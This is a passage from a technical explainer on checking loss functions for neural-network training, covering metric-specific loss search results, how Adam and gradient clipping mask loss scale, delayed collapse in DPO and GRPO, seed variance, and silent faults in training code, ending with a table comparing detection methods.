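AutoLoss-Zero, by Li and colleagues, searched for loss functions for image segmentation, in which a network assigns each pixel to a category. One loss it found did very well on its target metric but very badly on almost all the others. Boundary F1 measures how well the outlines of objects match the correct ones, and mean IoU measures how well the regions overlap, averaged over the categories.

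| Loss | Boundary F1 | Mean IoU | Pixels correct | Pixels correct, averaged over categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 65.3 | 78.7 | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Searched for mean IoU | 66.0 | 80.7 | 95.7% | 89.1% |
| Searched for boundary F1 | 79.8 | 6.0 | 73.8% | 7.3% |

With the last loss, the network labeled nearly three quarters of the pixels correctly but only 7.3% in the average category. It probably assigned most of each image to one or two common categories. Li and colleagues also tried this loss with three other combinations of network and dataset. Boundary F1 was between 71.3 and 78.3 and mean IoU was between 5.1 and 9.3, so the low mean IoU was not limited to one run.

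This loss had passed the direct optimization test, which used only boundary F1. Repeating the test with a second metric might have exposed the damage without training a network, but a person has to choose that metric. The choice of first metric also matters, since the loss found by searching on mean IoU slightly beat cross-entropy on all four measures.

Preference losses carry the same risk. In the example where the preferred answer became 20 times less likely, the pair still counts as correctly ranked because ρ is positive. A search that scored losses by ranking accuracy would count this as an improvement.

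### What the optimizer does to the gradient

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter: m for the gradient and v for its square. It then changes the parameter by

−η × m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies both m and √v by 10, so the step hardly changes unless the gradient is small enough for ε to matter. With a steady gradient of 0.001, the step is 0.99999η. With a steady gradient of 10⁻⁹ it is only 0.09η, and multiplying the loss by 100 raises it to 0.91η.

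Adam therefore cancels most of the 50-fold difference between the starting slopes of the two IPO versions at β = 0.1. It also weakens the benefit of a fading gradient. The DPO slope is about 75 times smaller at x = 5 than at x = 0, so a pair at x = 5 contributes little to the gradient of a batch where the other pairs are near zero. But if every pair reaches x = 5, m and √v shrink together, and the steps return to roughly their old size as long as the gradients keep pointing the same way.

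Gradient clipping can also hide the scale of a loss. Tran and Dang capped the gradient's size at 1 when they fine-tuned a small model on medical questions. After the warmup, the median size before clipping was about 3.24 and the gradient exceeded the cap at every step, so doubling the loss would not have changed those steps.

Gradient clipping limits the size of an update but not the influence of one extreme pair. CELL's slope is unbounded, so in a batch with 63 pairs at x = 0 and one at x = −10, the 63 together supply less than half a percent of the total slope. Clipping scales every pair's contribution by the same factor, so the extreme pair still sets the direction of the update.

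Derived slopes therefore say little about the size of the steps in training, and they cannot replace runs at several learning rates.

### Long runs and random seeds

Some losses work for a while and then do harm. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a summarization task and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those it wrote before training. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries.

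| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

DPO is slightly ahead of SquaredPO after one training pass, though the difference is within the noise, and far behind after four. The researchers used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO. *ACPO* (2026) describes a similar delay in models that handle images and text. Under DPO, preferred answers gained at first and declined markedly after step 1,000.

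Delayed failure also occurs in reinforcement learning. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, used GRPO to train models that answer questions with a search engine. Between about steps 60 and 120, correct answers became less likely while the reward rose and the gradients stayed stable. After step 120, their likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong answers began with a correct search. GRPO penalizes every action in a wrong answer, so it also penalized these correct searches.

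The outcome can also depend on the random seed. One RLDiscover program returned 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 on three seeds, so it learned the task once and failed twice. The program it evolved from returned between 3.9 and 9.8. If the newer program's true success rate is one in three, a single-run test would reject it two thirds of the time, and three runs would all fail about 30% of the time.

Three seeds can also give a misleading average, as they did for another RLDiscover program, on the MountainCar task. A run either reaches the goal, with a return of about −130, or fails with exactly −200. Li and colleagues first ran three seeds, two of which failed, and got an average of −178.6. They later ran ten, of which only two failed, and the average was −144.9. A test of the loss function gives the same result for every seed, so it cannot predict these failures.

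### Faults outside the loss function

A correct loss can also run inside a faulty training program. In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues used Amazon's Plumbline system on five models and three training frameworks. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, meaning that training continued without an error while the loss kept falling.

In one silent fault, the mask that selects which tokens count toward GLM-5.3-Flash's loss left out the token that ends a reply, so training did not teach the model to stop. In another case, the code that loaded gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of 32 matrices. The matrices were square, so no size check failed. The training loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, then fell.

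A third fault came from keeping the weights in bf16. At a learning rate of 0.000005, 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old values after rounding. A steeper loss would hardly help, because Adam's steps would stay about the size of the learning rate and rounding would still discard them.

Preference training could hide a fault like the swapped matrices. If the trained and reference models both load through the same faulty code, they initially compute the same wrong log-probabilities, so ρ is 0 for every pair and the DPO loss starts at its usual 0.693. A tester has to compare the log-probabilities with those from a trusted program to find the fault.

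Faults in the data can matter more than faults in the arithmetic. Tran and Dang found 17 faults, and the one with the largest effect on the model was in the formatting of the text. It changed the loss on held-out examples by 0.15, about 500 times as much as the arithmetic faults did. In a search for loss functions, a fault of this kind affects every candidate. If the fault harms some candidates more than others, the search may select a loss function because it suits the faulty program.

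### How far short training runs close the gap

A short training run includes the network, the optimizer and the data, so it can detect some of these faults if it records more than the loss and the reward. Deng and colleagues detected displacement after a single update. Pipano and colleagues found that early drops in probability nearly always continued. Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first pass became even less likely in each of the next three. In the search-engine experiments, the likelihood of correct answers declined for about 60 steps before the collapse, so a run of 100 steps could have given a warning.

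Such a warning doesn't prove harm. Preferred answers also lost probability under SquaredPO, though by a smaller amount, and its win rate held steady. Someone has to read the model's new outputs to decide whether the displacement is harmless.

Short runs give a rough ranking of candidates. In RLDiscover, scores after 50,000 steps had a correlation of 0.73 with scores after the full million, and scores after 200,000 steps had a correlation of 0.80. Li and colleagues caution that much of the 0.73 comes from differences between tasks, not between candidates for the same task. They also tried selecting programs by the shortest runs alone. On four tasks for one algorithm, the selected programs averaged 0.728, compared with 0.784 for the full method, partly because some programs that scored well early did badly later. That version of the search also lacked two other features of the full method,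 so the short runs don't explain the whole difference. On one driving task, that version scored higher than the full method, 0.957 compared with 0.907.

The reply is weakest for faults outside the loss. Plumbline runs training for 100 steps and checks that each run follows its settings and remains stable. At least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that passed. Checks that compare one part of training with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the 32.

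Detecting failures that appear late in training or only with some random seeds requires full-length runs, and a search has enough compute to do these only for its finalists. RLDiscover trains five finalists with three seeds each, which takes about 29 of the 87 GPU-hours in a search.

In the table below, "warns" means that a test shows the loss is open to a fault, not that the fault will occur.

| Fault | Property tests, symbolic or random | Gradient comparison | Low-precision sweep | Direct optimization | Short training run | What else it needs |
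|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed slope at the start | catch it | catches it with an independent formula | misses | catches it | catches it if it measures ranking | a check of the whole curve if the loss is not convex |
| Stop-gradient missing from a weight | miss | catches it with an independent formula | misses | misses | may miss | nothing more |
| Overflow at extreme inputs | mostly miss | misses | catches it | misses | catches it only if training reaches those inputs | nothing more |
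| Preferred answer loses probability | warn | misses | misses | misses | catches it if it records log-probabilities | a person to read the answers |
| Length bias | warn | misses | misses | misses | may catch it if it records answer lengths | a decision on how length should count |
| Wrong target | miss | misses | misses | may catch it with a second metric | catches it with a second metric | a person to choose the metrics |
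| Unsuitable step size | warn of unbounded slopes | misses | misses | misses | catches severe cases | runs at several learning rates |
| Collapse late in training | miss | misses | misses | misses | may show early signs | full-length runs |
| Failure on some seeds | miss | misses | misses | misses | unreliable with one seed | several full-length runs |
| Fault outside the loss function | miss | misses | misses | misses | misses many | comparison with a trusted program |
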